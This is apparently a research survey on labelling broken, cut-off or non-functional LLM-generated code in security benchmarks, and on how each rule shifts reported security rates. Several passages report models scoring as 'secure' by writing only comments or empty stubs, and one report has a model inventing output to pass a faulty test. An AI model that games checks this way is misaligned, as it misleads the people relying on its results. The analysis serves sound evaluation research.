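Some code is over-strict because of a bug. A C++ function by Gemma-4-26B had to allow redirects to `example.com` and its subdomains and block lookalikes such as `example.com.attacker.com`. The code was clearly meant to allow subdomains, but it compared only the end of the address, from the last dot onward (`.com`), with `.example.com`. These never match, so the function blocked the legitimate address `music.example.com` as well as the lookalike. The security test passed despite the bug.

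The "secure but not working" group mixes deliberate restrictions, failed attempts at the right defence, and programs that never reach the dangerous operation. Labelling the whole group "secure" gives the model credit for all three, while labelling it "insecure" penalises code that stopped the attack.

### Gaps in the functional tests

A functional test can distinguish over-strict code from working code only if it includes an input that the code wrongly rejects. If the header test above had used only `en-US`, the over-strict function would have passed both tests and counted as working and secure. This happened with tests that SecGent's own model wrote. In two cases, a repair made the function reject every header value containing a space, but the generated test still passed because its only example was `en-US`. CWEval's test caught the error because it includes valid values with spaces, such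 as `gzip, deflate`.

For this reason, Santos de Moura and colleagues call code that passes CWEval's functional tests "functionally plausible" rather than correct. The tests in *SeCodePLT* run 90.92% of the lines in its Python code on average, and the paper attributes most of the rest to redundant return statements and error handling unrelated to the weakness. But *line coverage*, the share of lines that run during a test, does not measure whether the test checks the result of those lines.

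The C and C++ tests in *SeCodePLT* may be more lenient still. The benchmark creates them by *fuzzing* the fixed version of a program (running it on many automatically varied inputs) and keeping the inputs that do not crash it. For flaws that cause crashes, it accepts a repair if none of the tests crash. A function that returns immediately could pass if the rest of the project tolerates it. The paper acknowledges that passing all the tests does not guarantee correctness, but a manual check of some accepted repairs found nearly all of them correct.

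Functional tests can also fail code that works. A test for `find_user` might expect each row as a tuple and reject a function that returns the same data as a dictionary. If the prompt did not specify the format, the test is at fault. One of SecGent's generated tests was more clearly wrong. It required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, which `ls -l` does not print. The original program was correct and passed both CWEval tests. To pass the faulty test, the model added an invented line to the listing, which broke the program.

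Mismatched formats appear to be fairly common in larger tasks. When *BaxBench* gave models an exact specification of the application's interface instead of a looser description, the share of applications that passed the functional tests on the first attempt rose by 5.8–9.6%. Some of the failures under the looser description were therefore probably working applications that used, for example, a different address or field name than the tests expected. An exploit sent to the wrong address gets an error, so a security test that looks only for a successful attack would mark such an application secure without having reached the target code.

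## Secure, insecure, excluded or a separate class: the case for each label

The tools return no result for some broken outputs, and for others they return one that has little to do with security, so researchers still have to decide how to label these outputs. They have six main options: count the outputs as secure, count them as insecure, exclude them, put them in a separate class, judge the code as written, or repair it and label the repaired version. Each option is based on a different idea of what a security label measures, and most published studies combine two or three of them.

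### Secure, because nobody can attack it

An attacker can exploit only a program that runs, and the version of `find_user` with the missing bracket does not run. Someone who calls it vulnerable is describing a repaired version that does not exist yet. On this view, a study that aims not to exaggerate the danger of generated code should count only flaws that an attacker could use.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) were similarly cautious, marking a Copilot suggestion as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness. Some suggestions built an SQL query by joining strings but ended before sending it to a database. The researchers thought longer suggestions would probably have been open to SQL injection, but they marked the short ones as non-vulnerable. If the code called a function that it never defined, such as `construct_sql()`, they assumed the function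 was safe.

Labelling broken code as secure makes an empty file an ideal answer. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model trained with SVEN, a method that puts a short sequence of learned vectors before the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. The task was to write a web function that pings an address, and the model wrote only a few comments about the ping command's arguments. This output has no vulnerabilities, but no developer would accept it.

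Labeling broken code secure can distort an experiment's results. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* tested adding a comment stressing security before each prompt and found that models often replied with only comments. In the most extreme case, StarCoder2 7B's security rate, which ignores whether the code works, rose from 61.3% to 81.7% with the added comment, while the share of its programs that passed the functional tests fell from 73.0% to 19.6%.

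A defence can also produce empty outputs by design. Fu's team developed *constrained decoding*, which forces certain strings, such as the name of a safe function, into the code and blocks others. According to *Security-by-Design*, the implementation returns no code if the required strings are missing. If empty outputs count as secure, each of these failures improves the method's score.

A developer may also repair broken code without removing its vulnerability, for example by adding a missing bracket but keeping a flawed query. Some broken code needs very little repair. When Siddiq, Devareddy and da Silva Santos (2023), in *SALLM*, tested models on 100 security-related Python tasks, less than 1% of GPT-4's raw replies compiled, mainly because GPT-4 had written explanations around the code. After an automatic clean-up, 89% compiled. A rule that labels broken code secure would have labelled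 almost all of the raw replies secure.

The rule is therefore useful only for counting the outputs that an attacker could exploit as written, for instance in a system that runs generated code automatically and never tries to fix it.

### Insecure, or at least not acceptable

Fu and colleagues reason that developers want code that works and is safe, so their main score, secure-pass@1, measures how often a program is both. Peng and colleagues also use this joint rate as their main score. Broken programs count against the model just as vulnerable ones do, so a model can't raise its score by writing only comments.

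*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced SafeCoder, a method that trains a model on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions alongside ordinary programming examples. It raised the security rate of CodeLlama 7B from 57.0% to 91.2%. The model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises, also rose from 28.6% to 35.9%, so the training seemed to have made it safer without making it worse at programming.

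But those two results came from different tasks. Peng's team ran the trained model on CWEval, which tests each program for both function and security. Its programs passed the functional tests half as often as the original model's (15.4% against 30.8%), and the share that passed both kinds of test fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code while keeping its skill at other tasks.

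The same figures also show the rule's weakness. Among the programs that worked, the secure share rose slightly after the training, from 45% to 48%. The joint rate fell because a smaller share of programs worked, but a reader who took it as a measure of security would conclude that the model had become more dangerous.

Calling every output outside the joint rate "insecure" makes the confusion worse. StarCoder2 7B, with the security comment before each prompt, had a joint rate of 13.7%. Almost all of the remaining 86.3% failed the functional tests, and only about 6% of all outputs were working programs with a detected weakness, so the 86.3% can accurately be called "not acceptable" but not "vulnerable".

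Merging the two kinds of failure also hides a difference that matters to users. Peng and colleagues point out that developers can easily spot and discard code that does not work, but often miss a vulnerability in working code. The joint rate is best for comparing models as programming tools, because either kind of failure makes the code less useful to the developer.

### Excluded, because there is nothing to judge

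A program is secure if an attacker cannot make it do something it should not. If the program doesn't do what it should, one can argue that the question of whether it is secure has no answer. On this basis, *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (Ren, 2026) proposes measuring the share of functionally correct outputs that fail on security. This is the same measure as the conditional vulnerability rate. The "false confidence" is the trust that people place in code because it works.

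Ren argues mainly that dividing the number of vulnerable programs by the number of all outputs mixes up changes in coding ability with changes in security. A model that learns to write more working programs will also tend to write more working programs with security flaws, even if each working program is no more likely to have one. Dividing by the number of working programs avoids this. Ren advises against publishing the rate alone and asks for at least the share of functionally correct outputs beside it.

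A weaker form of exclusion removes only code that does not parse or compile. For SVEN, *Large Language Models for Code* (2023) sampled 25 programs per task, removed duplicates and programs that did not parse or compile, and ran a CodeQL query for the relevant weakness on the rest. The evaluation of SafeCoder sampled 100 programs per task and also dropped those that did not parse or compile. In both, functionally wrong programs stayed in the data and counted as secure unless CodeQL flagged them. The ping function that contained only comments is valid Python, so it passes this filter.

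Removing duplicates, as the SVEN evaluation did, also distorts the security rate. Fu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once. Removing duplicates raises its security rate to 50%, although a developer would get a secure program only one time in ten.

The general objection to excluding broken programs is that the remaining ones may differ in security from those removed. Exclusion can also remove whole tasks. The SVEN study left out three weaknesses for SantaCoder (null pointer dereference, use after free and integer overflow) because the model, which is small and had little training in C and C++, so often wrote code that did not compile. This was sensible, since a rate based on the few remaining programs would have meant little. But SantaCoder's overall security rate therefore covers a different set of tasks from the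 other models' rates, and nobody can tell whether that set is easier or harder.

Researchers who exclude broken outputs also have to decide what to do with a task on which no output works. Ren drops the task. Fu and colleagues' second score, `secure@k_pass`, covers only working programs but gives such a task a zero, the same score it would get if all its working programs were vulnerable. Both could describe their method as "security among working programs", so a paper needs to specify which convention it uses.

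Exclusion of all non-working code suits the question of how often code is unsafe when it appears to be fine.

### A class of its own

With a third label, "broken", researchers avoid claiming anything about a program's security that the tools have not established. *SeCodePLT* uses a third label for all functionally incorrect code. A researcher who has stored three classes can also later count the broken programs as secure, count them as insecure or drop them. If the data file contains only "secure" for a program that Bandit skipped, nobody can tell that it was skipped without running the tools again.

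In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting empty generations as well as average scores. They suspect that a model could achieve a high security rate by generating empty functions and stubs, which contain nothing for an analyzer to flag.

A third class is difficult to use in practice because most measures are defined for two. The AUC compares positive examples with negative ones, so it cannot include a third class. To calculate a vulnerability rate, evaluators must decide whether to count broken programs in the denominator. A third class therefore postpones the decision, but without losing information.

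A separate "broken" class can also hide too much. It would group a refusal, a program with a missing bracket and an over-strict function that blocks the attack, although a researcher would learn very different things about the model from each. CWEval gives separate verdicts on function and security, which produces four classes and separates the over-strict function from the program with the missing bracket. But the security verdict means little for programs that do not build, so for them "broken" with a recorded reason is more informative than a formal fail.

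This rule is better for storing results than for reporting them, and it suits studies where the cause of the failure matters.

### Judge the code as written

In the missing-bracket version of `find_user`, the model made the insecure choice of joining the name to the query instead of using a placeholder. It did so well before the end of the last line, where it left out the bracket. The missing bracket doesn't change that choice, so a label for the choice should be "insecure" in both versions.

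The approach works best if a program's security depends on a small part of its text, and there is some evidence that it does. SVEN's training treats only the code changed in a security fix as relevant to security and the rest of the function as neutral. The SafeCoder paper tested this distinction. StarCoder 1B's security rate was 79.9% when it learned from all the tokens in each function and 92.1% when the security part of the training used only the changed tokens. For Phi-2, the figures were 80.3% and 90.9%. If the relevant lines are intact, an error elsewhere in the file need not prevent the code from being labelled secure or insecure.

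But ordinary analyzers often cannot read those lines, so labeling them takes a person, a language model or a text pattern. Judges can disagree even about code that parses. Tessa and colleagues show a function that decodes a login token and passes it to `cPickle.loads`, a Python call that can execute commands hidden in the data. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the function, but CodeQL reported nothing because it lost track of the data at a `try` block. Broken code leaves more room for disagreement, so the judges need written criteria. For example, the criteria have to cover a query that the program builds by joining strings but never executes. Pearce's team called this non-vulnerable, but a researcher interested in the model's choices could reasonably call it insecure.

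The rule has nothing to offer if the model never wrote the decisive line. Fu and colleagues make this point about unfinished programs in general: code that has not yet checked its input may still do so further down. The exact place where the text stops can matter. One of the SVEN tasks asks for a C program that reserves memory and reads 100 characters into it. A safe program first checks that the reservation succeeded. Suppose the output ends here:

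```c
char* buf = malloc(1024);
```

The check could still have followed, so the choice is open. But if the output continues for one more line, the program has used the memory without checking it, and nothing that comes later can repair that:

```c
char* buf = malloc(1024);
fgets(buf, 1024, stdin);
```

A missing safeguard is evidence of an insecure choice only if the program continues past the point where the safeguard was needed. Judges therefore need an "undecided" label for programs that stop before that point, and the researcher needs a further rule for handling those programs. Reading the code is still the most direct way to find out what a model tends to write.

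### Repair the code, then label it

Repair turns a broken program into one that ordinary tools can handle. Pearce's team used a script that made simple edits, such as adding or removing a single brace, and discarded suggestions that still did not compile or parse. *SALLM* extracts the first block of code from a reply, adds the prompt to the front if the model has not repeated it, and deletes everything from the point where the model seems to have started something new, such as another function or class. On average, this raised the share of programs that compiled from 15% to 75%, and Siddiq and colleagues removed those that still did not compile.

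Extracting the code and restoring the prompt correct faults in the harness, so there is little reason to object to either. Deleting the extra code is riskier because it changes what the model wrote. For example, a model may write a function that calls a helper to check a file path, and define that helper further down. The deletion can remove the helper but leave the call to it. The program's label then depends on how the analyzer treats the missing function.

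The larger the repair, the less the label describes the original model. Repairing the missing-bracket version takes one character and doesn't change the query. The cut-off version needs a whole query. If another language model writes that query, the label depends on whether that model joins strings or uses a placeholder.

Some repair systems are meant to change the code's security. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026), a compiler first checks each program. If compilation fails, the error messages go into the prompt for the next attempt. Otherwise, CodeQL checks the program for weaknesses, and its findings go into the prompt. This is a sensible way to get better code, but the final program reflects the whole system, so it cannot serve as a label for the first draft.

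Repair is easiest to defend if only one small edit makes the code valid and that edit does not touch the lines that matter for security. The label then shows how dangerous the code would be in a realistic case, after a developer's quick fix.

### The six rules on the SQL example

The table applies each rule to the four versions of `find_user`. "Excluded" here means the researcher drops all code that does not work, and "repaired" means a script fixes only the syntax.

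| Rule | Working | Missing bracket | Cut-off | Do-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Insecure | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Insecure or not acceptable | Insecure | Not acceptable | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Excluded | Insecure | No label | No label | No label |
| Separate class | Insecure | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Judged as written | Insecure | Insecure | Undecided | Undecided |
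| Repaired | Insecure | Insecure | Depends on the repair | Secure |

All six rules give the same result for the working version, so readers could not tell from a data set of such programs which rule its creators had used. For the missing-bracket version, the rules give five different results. It counts as insecure under two of them, judging the text and repairing the code. Those two will usually give the same result for this kind of error, because the repair leaves the flawed line unchanged.

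The do-nothing version is the hardest to label. A syntax-repair script leaves it unchanged, and an analyzer finds no flaws in it. A researcher who excludes only code that does not parse will keep it in the data as secure. But the model made no decision about SQL in this function, so a judge reading the code should leave it undecided.

### Who uses which rule

The table separates code that does not build from code that runs but does the wrong thing, because published studies often treat the two differently.

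| Work | Code that does not parse or build | Code that runs but does the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Repaired if a simple edit is enough, otherwise excluded | Secure unless it definitely contains the weakness |
| *Large Language Models for Code* (SVEN) | Excluded | Secure unless CodeQL finds the weakness |
| Siddiq and colleagues (*SALLM*) | Repaired by script, otherwise excluded | Secure unless CodeQL or a security test detects a weakness |
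| *The FormAI Dataset* | Excluded | Labelled by formal verification, whatever the program does |
| *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (SafeCoder) | Excluded | Secure unless CodeQL finds the weakness |
| Fu and colleagues (CodeGuard+), joint score | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Fu and colleagues (CodeGuard+), second score | Excluded, but a task without working code scores zero | Excluded, but a task without working code scores zero |
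| Peng and colleagues (CWEval) | Not acceptable in the main score | Not acceptable in the main score, with a separate security verdict |
| Ren | Excluded | Excluded |

*The FormAI Dataset* (2023) contains 112,000 C programs written by GPT-3.5, all of which compile. The tool ESBMC labelled them using *formal verification*, which analyses a program's possible runs mathematically instead of testing individual inputs. According to the survey *ESBMC* (2026), the tool checks for memory-safety errors, arithmetic overflow and failed assertions within a fixed bound. A program with a clean result may still have one of these errors beyond the bound, or a weakness such as SQL injection, which involves none of them.

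The earlier studies, up to SafeCoder, mostly exclude code that does not build and count the rest as secure unless a tool flags it. StarCoder's results in *SALLM* show how this can make security scores hard to interpret. Of the five models, it was the worst at writing working code, with only 5.5–9.2% of its programs passing the functional tests. It also had the lowest vulnerability scores, and Siddiq and colleagues conclude that by this measure it generated more secure code than GPT-4. The scores do not show whether StarCoder wrote safer code or wrote so little of what the tasks required that the flaw could rarely occur.

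The older rules were partly necessary because the usual security prompts came without functional tests and were often too vague to test. Fu and colleagues had to rewrite 91 of them. In the memory task above, they added an instruction to print the characters so that a test could compare the output with the input. In tasks with a database, they replaced MySQL, which needs a server, with SQLite, which needs only a file. Once such tests exist, there is much less reason to count functionally wrong code as secure by default.

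### Which rule fits which question

A study of the risk to users should focus on code that people are likely to run. Developers tend to discard code that plainly fails, so the best starting point is to exclude non-working programs and report both the share of programs that work and the vulnerability rate among those. Programs that need only an obvious small fix are a borderline case, and repairing and labelling them separately would show how much they add to the risk. This avoids understating the risk by counting them as secure, or greatly overstating it by counting every broken program as insecure.

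The joint rate is the better measure of the *quality of a model*. A model that answers hard tasks with empty functions should not score higher than one that attempts them, and only the joint rate guarantees this. It should still appear next to the functional and conditional rates, because a low joint rate can come from either poor programming or insecure code.

To study what the model represented while it was writing, a researcher needs labels that reflect the model's choices about security and are unaffected by its other mistakes. *Security-by-Design* offers some evidence that models represent security and correctness separately. It used pairs of code snippets to find a direction in each model's activations that separates secure from vulnerable code, and another that separates correct code from code with a subtle bug. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for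 identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Python, the similarity between the security and correctness directions was 0.02 for Llama 3.1 and 0.09 for Llama 2, but it was higher for models that specialise in code, up to 0.44 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The security directions for Python and C++ were much closer to each other, at 0.85–0.95 in all five models.

If a model represents security and correctness largely separately, a label that merges them trains a probe on a mixture of the two. A probe trained on the label "not acceptable" can succeed by detecting that the code will not work. If broken code is labelled "secure", the probe can learn to treat signs of failure as signs of security. The evidence is indirect, since the snippets were existing code and we can infer little about missing brackets or cut-off programs from their subtle bugs. But it supports judging the text, which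 means labelling the missing-bracket version insecure and giving the cut-off and do-nothing versions no security label.

The right label also depends on the claim the probe is meant to support. Sternfeld and colleagues make their forecast before the model has written any code. The joint label is appropriate for such a forecast, and broken programs belong among the negatives. A successful forecast shows that the activations contain information about whether the code will be acceptable. But a claim that the model represents an approaching vulnerability would require labels that separate insecure code from code that merely fails.

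## How the choice changes the reported security rate

Suppose model A writes 1,000 programs and 700 of them work. Of the working programs, 420 are secure and 280 are insecure. The 300 broken programs include 100 that do not parse and 200 that run but do the wrong thing. An analyzer reports a weakness in 30 of those 200. Depending on the labelling rule, model A's security rate is 72%, 65.6%, 60% or 42%.

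### Two models under four rules

Model B attempts the same tasks and also writes 1,000 programs, but only 500 work, and 275 of those are secure. Suppose that 200 of its broken programs do not parse, and that the analyzer flags 45 of the other 300, the same 15% as for model A.

| Rule for broken outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All count as secure | 720 / 1,000 = 72% | 775 / 1,000 = 77.5% |
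| Unparseable ones excluded, the rest secure unless flagged | 590 / 900 = 65.6% | 530 / 800 = 66.3% |
| All excluded | 420 / 700 = 60% | 275 / 500 = 55% |
| All count as insecure | 420 / 1,000 = 42% | 275 / 1,000 = 27.5% |

Model B looks safer under the top two rules, and model A looks safer under the bottom two. Model B wrote fewer programs that work but are insecure, 225 against model A's 280, but only because so few of its programs work. A working program picked at random is more likely to be insecure if it comes from model B.

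Two numbers determine three of these rates. If *w* is the share of outputs that work and *s* is the share of working outputs that are secure, then:

```
all broken outputs count as secure:     1 − w(1 − s)
all broken outputs excluded:            s
all broken outputs count as insecure:   w × s
```

The highest and lowest of these rates differ by 1 − *w*, the share of broken outputs, so the choice of rule matters little for a strong model. In the 32-model comparison described earlier, about 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked and 28% worked but were insecure, so its rate would be 72%, 70% or 66%, depending on the rule. CodeLlama 70B passed the functional tests on 15% of the C tasks, so its highest and lowest rates would be 85 percentage points apart. Most models that researchers can probe are weaker ones, for which the choice matters more.

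### The rules inside the standard measures

Papers on secure code generation often report four measures, and each contains a labelling rule. Fu and colleagues define three of them for a set of prompts with *n* samples each. For each prompt, *c* is the number of samples that pass the functional tests, and *b* is the number of those that also pass the security check. C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *a*.

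```
pass@k         = average over prompts of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
secure-pass@k  = average over prompts of  1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)
secure@k_pass  = average over prompts of  1 − C(c − b, k) / C(c, k)
```

The fraction in the `pass@k` formula is the chance that *k* randomly drawn samples all fail, so subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one works. If three of ten samples work, `pass@2` is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. When *k* = 1, the formulas reduce to *c*/*n*, *b*/*n* and *b*/*c*, so `pass@1` is the share of outputs that work and `secure-pass@1` is the joint rate.

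The fourth measure is the *SVEN security rate*, which *Large Language Models for Code* introduced along with the SVEN method. It needs no functional tests:

```
SVEN security rate = unique compilable programs without a finding
                     / unique compilable programs
```

| Measure | Code that does not parse or compile | Functionally wrong code | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pass@1` | Failure | Failure | 70% |
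| `secure-pass@1` | Not acceptable | Not acceptable | 42% |
| `secure@1_pass` | Excluded | Excluded | 60% |
| SVEN security rate | Excluded | Secure unless flagged | 65.6% |

For model A, the SVEN rate is 65.6% only if no two programs are identical, and `secure@1_pass` is 60% only if every prompt has the same mix of working, secure and broken samples.

### The same programs under different measures

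Two papers report all four measures for the same outputs. Fu and colleagues tested SVEN on CodeGuard+, their benchmark of 91 prompts in Python and C/C++. They counted a program as vulnerable if either of two static analyzers, CodeQL or Sonar, flagged it. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* used the same benchmark to compare several methods, including its own, SCS-Code, which adds a security vector to the model's activations during code generation.

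In the table below, the "pooled" column gives the conditional secure rate, which is the share of all working programs that are secure. It equals the joint rate divided by the share of programs that work. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Working | SVEN security rate | Joint rate | Pooled | Published `secure@1_pass` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2.7B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 52 | 40.9 |
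| with SVEN | 43.0 | 71.9 | 29.1 | 68 | 51.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0 | 61.3 | 45.5 | 62 | 56.3 |
| with a security comment | 19.6 | 81.7 | 13.7 | 70 | 32.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 | 62 | 57.4 |
| with SafeCoder | 35.0 | 79.8 | 25.5 | 73 | 45.4 |
| with SCS-Code | 65.7 | 72.0 | 48.2 | 73 | 62.8 |

SVEN improves every security measure, but its security rate rises by 18 points and its joint rate by only 3. Fu and colleagues conclude that the security rate severely overestimates how secure the model is. The pooled figure supports a milder conclusion, because working programs did become safer, from 52% secure to 68%. The joint rate combines that gain with a drop in the number of programs that worked.

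The original SVEN evaluation could not have found this trade-off on its security tasks, because it tested whether code worked on a separate benchmark, HumanEval. *Large Language Models for Code* reports that the security rate of the same CodeGen model rose from 59.1% to 92.3% on 18 security scenarios, while its `pass@1` on HumanEval's general exercises fell only from 14.0% to 11.7%. The labelling rule does not explain why SVEN's security rate is lower on CodeGuard+, because both papers calculate the rate with the same formula. More likely reasons are that CodeGuard+ covers 34 types of weakness, only nine of which SVEN's training covered, and that the CodeGuard+ evaluation counts Sonar's findings as well as CodeQL's.

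The reversals are also larger on some single prompts than in the averages. Fu and colleagues looked at 33 prompts for the nine weaknesses covered in SVEN's training. On 11 of them, SVEN's security rate was equal to or higher than plain CodeGen's, but its joint rate was lower. One of these prompts asks for a web page that greets a user by name, and the risk is that the name contains a script. On that prompt, SVEN's security rate was 100% and CodeGen's was 22.8%, but SVEN's joint rate was 4% and CodeGen's was 18%.

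Another of the 11 prompts asks for code that removes an email address from a database. SVEN's joint rate was 74 points lower than CodeGen's. One of its answers ended with this line:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT ?", (email,))
```

The placeholder is the right defence against SQL injection, but the query doesn't use the user table. An analyzer finds nothing wrong with the code, and a researcher who judges it as written could also call it a secure choice, since the model kept the address separate from the command. Only the functional test shows that the program leaves the address in the database.

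The security comment has a more extreme effect on StarCoder2. It raises the security rate and the pooled figure but lowers the joint rate and `secure@1_pass`, so a paper could report the comment as a success or a failure. Many of the outputs contained only comments.

For CodeLlama, SafeCoder's security rate is 8 points higher than SCS-Code's, but its joint rate is 23 points lower. The pooled figures are both about 73%, so the difference in the joint rate comes almost entirely from SafeCoder's broken programs. Adding SCS-Code to SafeCoder gives the highest security rate of any CodeLlama variant, 83.0%, but a joint rate of only 28.3%.

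The paper's comparison for a second model, Mistral 7B, is less reliable. It gives SCS-Code a joint rate of 42.2%, below SafeCoder's 49.0%. But all four figures in its SCS-Code row nearly match those for unmodified CodeLlama in another of the paper's tables. That other table also lists Mistral with SCS-Code at 48.7%. If the row is a copying error, the two methods are nearly tied on Mistral.

Even with the joint rate, a comparison can reverse depending on *k*. *Security-by-Design* also tested the security comment on CWEval. For CodeLlama, it lowered `secure-pass@1` from 19.0% to 13.1% but raised `secure-pass@10` from 38.9% to 51.0%. With the comment, fewer samples were both working and secure, but they were spread over more of the tasks. The comment therefore hurts a developer who reads one answer but helps a system that generates ten answers and can test them all.

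### Prompts without a working sample

For StarCoder2 with the security comment, the last two columns of the table are 70% and 32.3%, though they should agree if both measure security among working programs. They can differ because Fu and colleagues calculate `secure@k_pass` for each prompt and then average over all prompts, counting those with no working sample as zero.

An example with three prompts and ten samples each shows how much this matters:

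| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Pooling all the working programs gives a security rate of 9 out of 10, or 90%. Averaging over the prompts that have a working program gives 50%. Averaging over all three prompts, with a zero for prompt 3, gives 33%.

Of StarCoder2's working programs, 70% were secure, but a reader could take the published 32.3% to mean that only about a third were. The published totals do not show how much of this gap comes from prompts with no working sample and how much comes from weighting prompts equally whether they have one working sample or ten. Prompts with no working sample were probably common, since fewer than one program in five worked.

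Scoring a prompt zero when it has no working sample makes the security rate partly a measure of whether the code works. With only one sample per prompt, `secure@1_pass` is exactly the joint rate, because a prompt scores one if its sample works and is secure, and zero if the sample is insecure or doesn't work.

Something similar happens if a prompt's samples resemble each other. Fu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing tokens. *Nucleus sampling* draws each token at random from the likeliest candidates, and *beam sampling* develops several partial programs side by side, using the model's probabilities to draw at random which ones to continue. These are their results for DeepseekCoder 33B, again with the pooled figure added:

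| Sampling | Working | Joint rate | Pooled | Published `secure@1_pass` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 78.8% | 46.5% | 59% | 56.1% |
| Beam | 80.7% | 46.6% | 58% | 47.4% |

With beam sampling, the joint rate and the pooled share hardly change, but `secure@1_pass` drops by 9 points and almost equals the joint rate. This is possible only if almost all samples worked for nearly every prompt that had a secure working sample. The samples for a prompt mostly worked or failed together, so more prompts probably had no working sample and scored zero. A reader who saw only the drop would wrongly think that beam sampling makes this model's working code less secure.

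The simplest remedy is to publish the number of working programs, the number of those that are secure, and the number of prompts without a working program. A reader can then calculate the pooled share of working programs that are secure and see how many prompts score zero because they have no working program.

### When a failed test counts as insecure

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-tested three hardening methods, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, on CodeSecEval, a benchmark of Python tasks. The low security rates it reports depend heavily on the opposite rule, which counts functional failures as insecure. PromSec has GPT-3.5 write a program, repairs the weaknesses an analyzer finds, and turns the repaired code into a better prompt. It repeats this until the analyzer finds nothing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

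CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o each judged the programs, and the benchmark's unit tests checked behaviour and security together. The table gives the results as percentages of the files that the researchers expected to receive:

| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
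| Unit tests: secure | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Unit tests: insecure | 27.6 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Unit tests: non-functional | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| No code generated | 20.6 | 26.6 | 0 |

The paper expects 670 files, from 67 completion prompts with ten samples each. Refusals and empty replies stay in this total, so they lower the secure rate just as insecure programs do. Measured with CodeQL, SVEN's secure rate is slightly higher than SafeCoder's as a share of expected files, but SafeCoder's is higher as a share of the files that exist, at 88% against 84%.

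The unit-test rows separate programs that could not run from programs that ran and failed. Tessa and colleagues label the second group "insecure", whatever the reason for the failure, so it would include both a program that returns the wrong date format and one that leaks a password. The 27.6% for SVEN is therefore an upper limit on the share of programs whose test failures matter for security.

The paper's main finding is that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. These figures are CodeQL's secure rate divided by the unit-test rate (98.5/13.3 for PromSec and 64.8/3.0 for SafeCoder). But CodeQL passes broken code unless it finds a weakness, while the unit tests fail all of it. The ratio combines the vulnerabilities CodeQL missed with every functional error, so it is a poor measure of how well CodeQL finds vulnerabilities.

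A related claim by Tessa and colleagues, that 37–60% of the "secure" outputs do not function, is better supported. Those percentages are shares of all expected files, and the table does not show how many of the non-functional files CodeQL passed. But CodeQL flagged so few files that, even if all of them were non-functional, non-functional files would still make up at least 44% of those it passed for SafeCoder, 50% for SVEN and 59% for PromSec.

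Some of the failures result more from how the tests are written than from faults in the code. One task asks for a function `create_private_key()` that generates an encryption key. PromSec produced a script that generates a suitable key and prints it. The researchers describe it as secure and functional as a standalone script, but it failed the tests because it doesn't define the function.

In another task, the model is prompted to decode a login token and load it with `cPickle`, the risky Python module from the earlier login example. The test supplies a token in JSON, which `cPickle` cannot read, so a program that follows the prompt literally cannot pass. A failure could therefore mean that the model made an insecure choice, made an ordinary mistake, or followed the prompt.

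### A consensus that exceeds one of its parts

Tessa and colleagues also report a stricter "consensus" rate. By their definition, a program is secure and functional only if CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all pass it and it also passes the unit tests. No more programs can pass all four checks than pass the unit tests alone, but the published consensus rates are higher than the unit-test rates for all three methods:

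| Method | Unit tests | GPT-4o | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 20.6% | 15.5% |

The consensus rate is nearly identical to GPT-4o's rate for SVEN and SafeCoder. For PromSec it is lower than GPT-4o's, as it would be if Bandit flagged some of the programs that GPT-4o passed. The calculation most likely combined the three security judges and left out the unit tests. If so, the "secure and functional" rate doesn't measure whether programs work, and broken programs without an obvious security flaw count as successes.

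The same pattern recurs in the paper's experiments with altered prompts. One alteration reverses the security advice in a comment, so that "validate inputs" becomes "disable input validation". SVEN's consensus rate then rises from 7.0% to 9.3%, while its unit-test rate falls from 5.8% to 1.3%. PromSec's consensus rate rises from 15.5% to 17.6%, while its unit-test rate falls from 13.3% to 3.1%. The bad advice would appear to have helped if only the consensus rates were reported. The unit-test rate is the better guide to how many programs were both secure and functional, despite the faults in individual tests.

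### Security gained by deleting code

A larger study, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), compared the same hardened and unhardened models task by task, which showed what happened to programs that had worked before. It tested SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding on two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with unit tests. SecCodePLT+ has 1,201 tasks, for which the researchers used a language model to write test inputs and took the expected results from the benchmark's reference programs.

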